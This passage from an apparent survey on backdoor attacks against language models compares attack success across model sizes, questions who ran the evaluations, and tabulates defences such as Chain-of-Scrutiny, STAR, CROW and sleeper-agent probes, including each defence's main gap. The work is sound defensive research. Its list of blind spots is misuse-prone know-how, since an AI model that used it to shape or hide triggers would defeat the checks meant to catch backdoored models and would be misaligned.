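Results from small models don't reliably predict whether an attack will work better or worse on larger ones. In BackdoorLLM, a backdoor planted by editing weights worked 99.5% of the time on a sentiment task in GPT-2, but only 60.7% in Llama 3 8B. BadChain showed the opposite pattern on GSM8K, where the share of responses with the attacker's exact answer rose from 44.8% in Llama 3 8B to 84.4% in the 70B version. Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to attacks on their reasoning, but in their common-sense results the same measure fell from 60.9% in Llama 2 13B to 9.3% in the 70B version.

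The effectiveness of defences also varies with model size. Chain-of-Scrutiny tends to improve as models get larger, while STAR's weakest results in its main test were on the two largest models. Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of weights became much less effective on large, complex models. Methods that reconstruct the trigger did better as models grew, but required much more computation.

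### Who ran the test?

Researchers usually know how to get the best results from their own method and may spend less effort on a rival's. Bullwinkel and colleagues retested two other scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and found lower detection rates than the original papers claimed. Depending on the model family, ICLScan detected between none and two-thirds of the backdoored models, even when given an exact description of what the backdoor did. A neutral tester might have got better results from ICLScan.

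Repeated tests are more informative when the testers have different interests. CROW did poorly against harmful compliance in Iwahana and colleagues' test, but the settings alone might have explained that result. CROW also failed on the same kind of backdoor in BackdoorLLM, a benchmark whose authors included two people who had helped develop CROW. The kind of backdoor is therefore probably part of the reason.

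### The main defences compared

For methods that repair a model or its output, the fifth column gives the effect on clean inputs where there is no false-positive rate.

| Defence | Access needed | Attacks tested | Largest model | False-positive evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | Text | Prompt backdoors; ShadowCoT | 70B | 1% or less to 77%, depending on task and model | Coherent reasoning from a false premise |
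| TraceGuard | Full chain of thought | Generated chains of three attack types | 20B verifier | 7.0–14.1% for three verifiers | Computation missing from the written chain |
| Critical-CoT | Weights | Prompt and trained backdoors that add a step | 20B | 1.0% of clean questions | Triggers based on topic or intention |
| STAR | Token probabilities with and without the prompt | Three prompt backdoors | 70B | Detection rates at 1%, 5% and 10% | Trained backdoors; unusual but honest prompts |
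| CleanGen | Token probabilities from two models | Trained backdoors that insert content or cause refusals | 7B | 2–54% in an adapted outside test | Prompt backdoors; corrupted reasoning |
| Defection probes | Hidden states | Sleeper agents | Size unpublished | AUROC above 0.99; no signal in clean Claude 2 | Corruption that begins during the reasoning |
| Probes on latent reasoning | Hidden states and labelled attacks | Backdoors in Coconut and SimCoT | 3B | None observed, but no clean-model result | May recognise only the trigger |
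| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | Two fixed triggers | 14B | 0 of 13 clean models | Triggers without fixed wording |
| Activation matching | Weights and a clean model | Eight trained backdoors | 9B | No rate for whole models | Ranks prompts but gives no verdict |
| Khilar's weights-only scan | Weights and several clean models | Fixed phrases | 0.5B | 0 of 6 clean models after a correction | Informed attackers |
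| CROW | Weights | Insults, refusals, inserted code, harmful compliance | 13B | Less helpful than after plain fine-tuning | Harmful compliance; corrupted reasoning |
| Dummy backdoor | Weights and knowledge of the harm | Harmful compliance; wrong arithmetic | 8B | Clean arithmetic accuracy changed by −8 to +2.5 points | Unknown harms; corrupted written steps |
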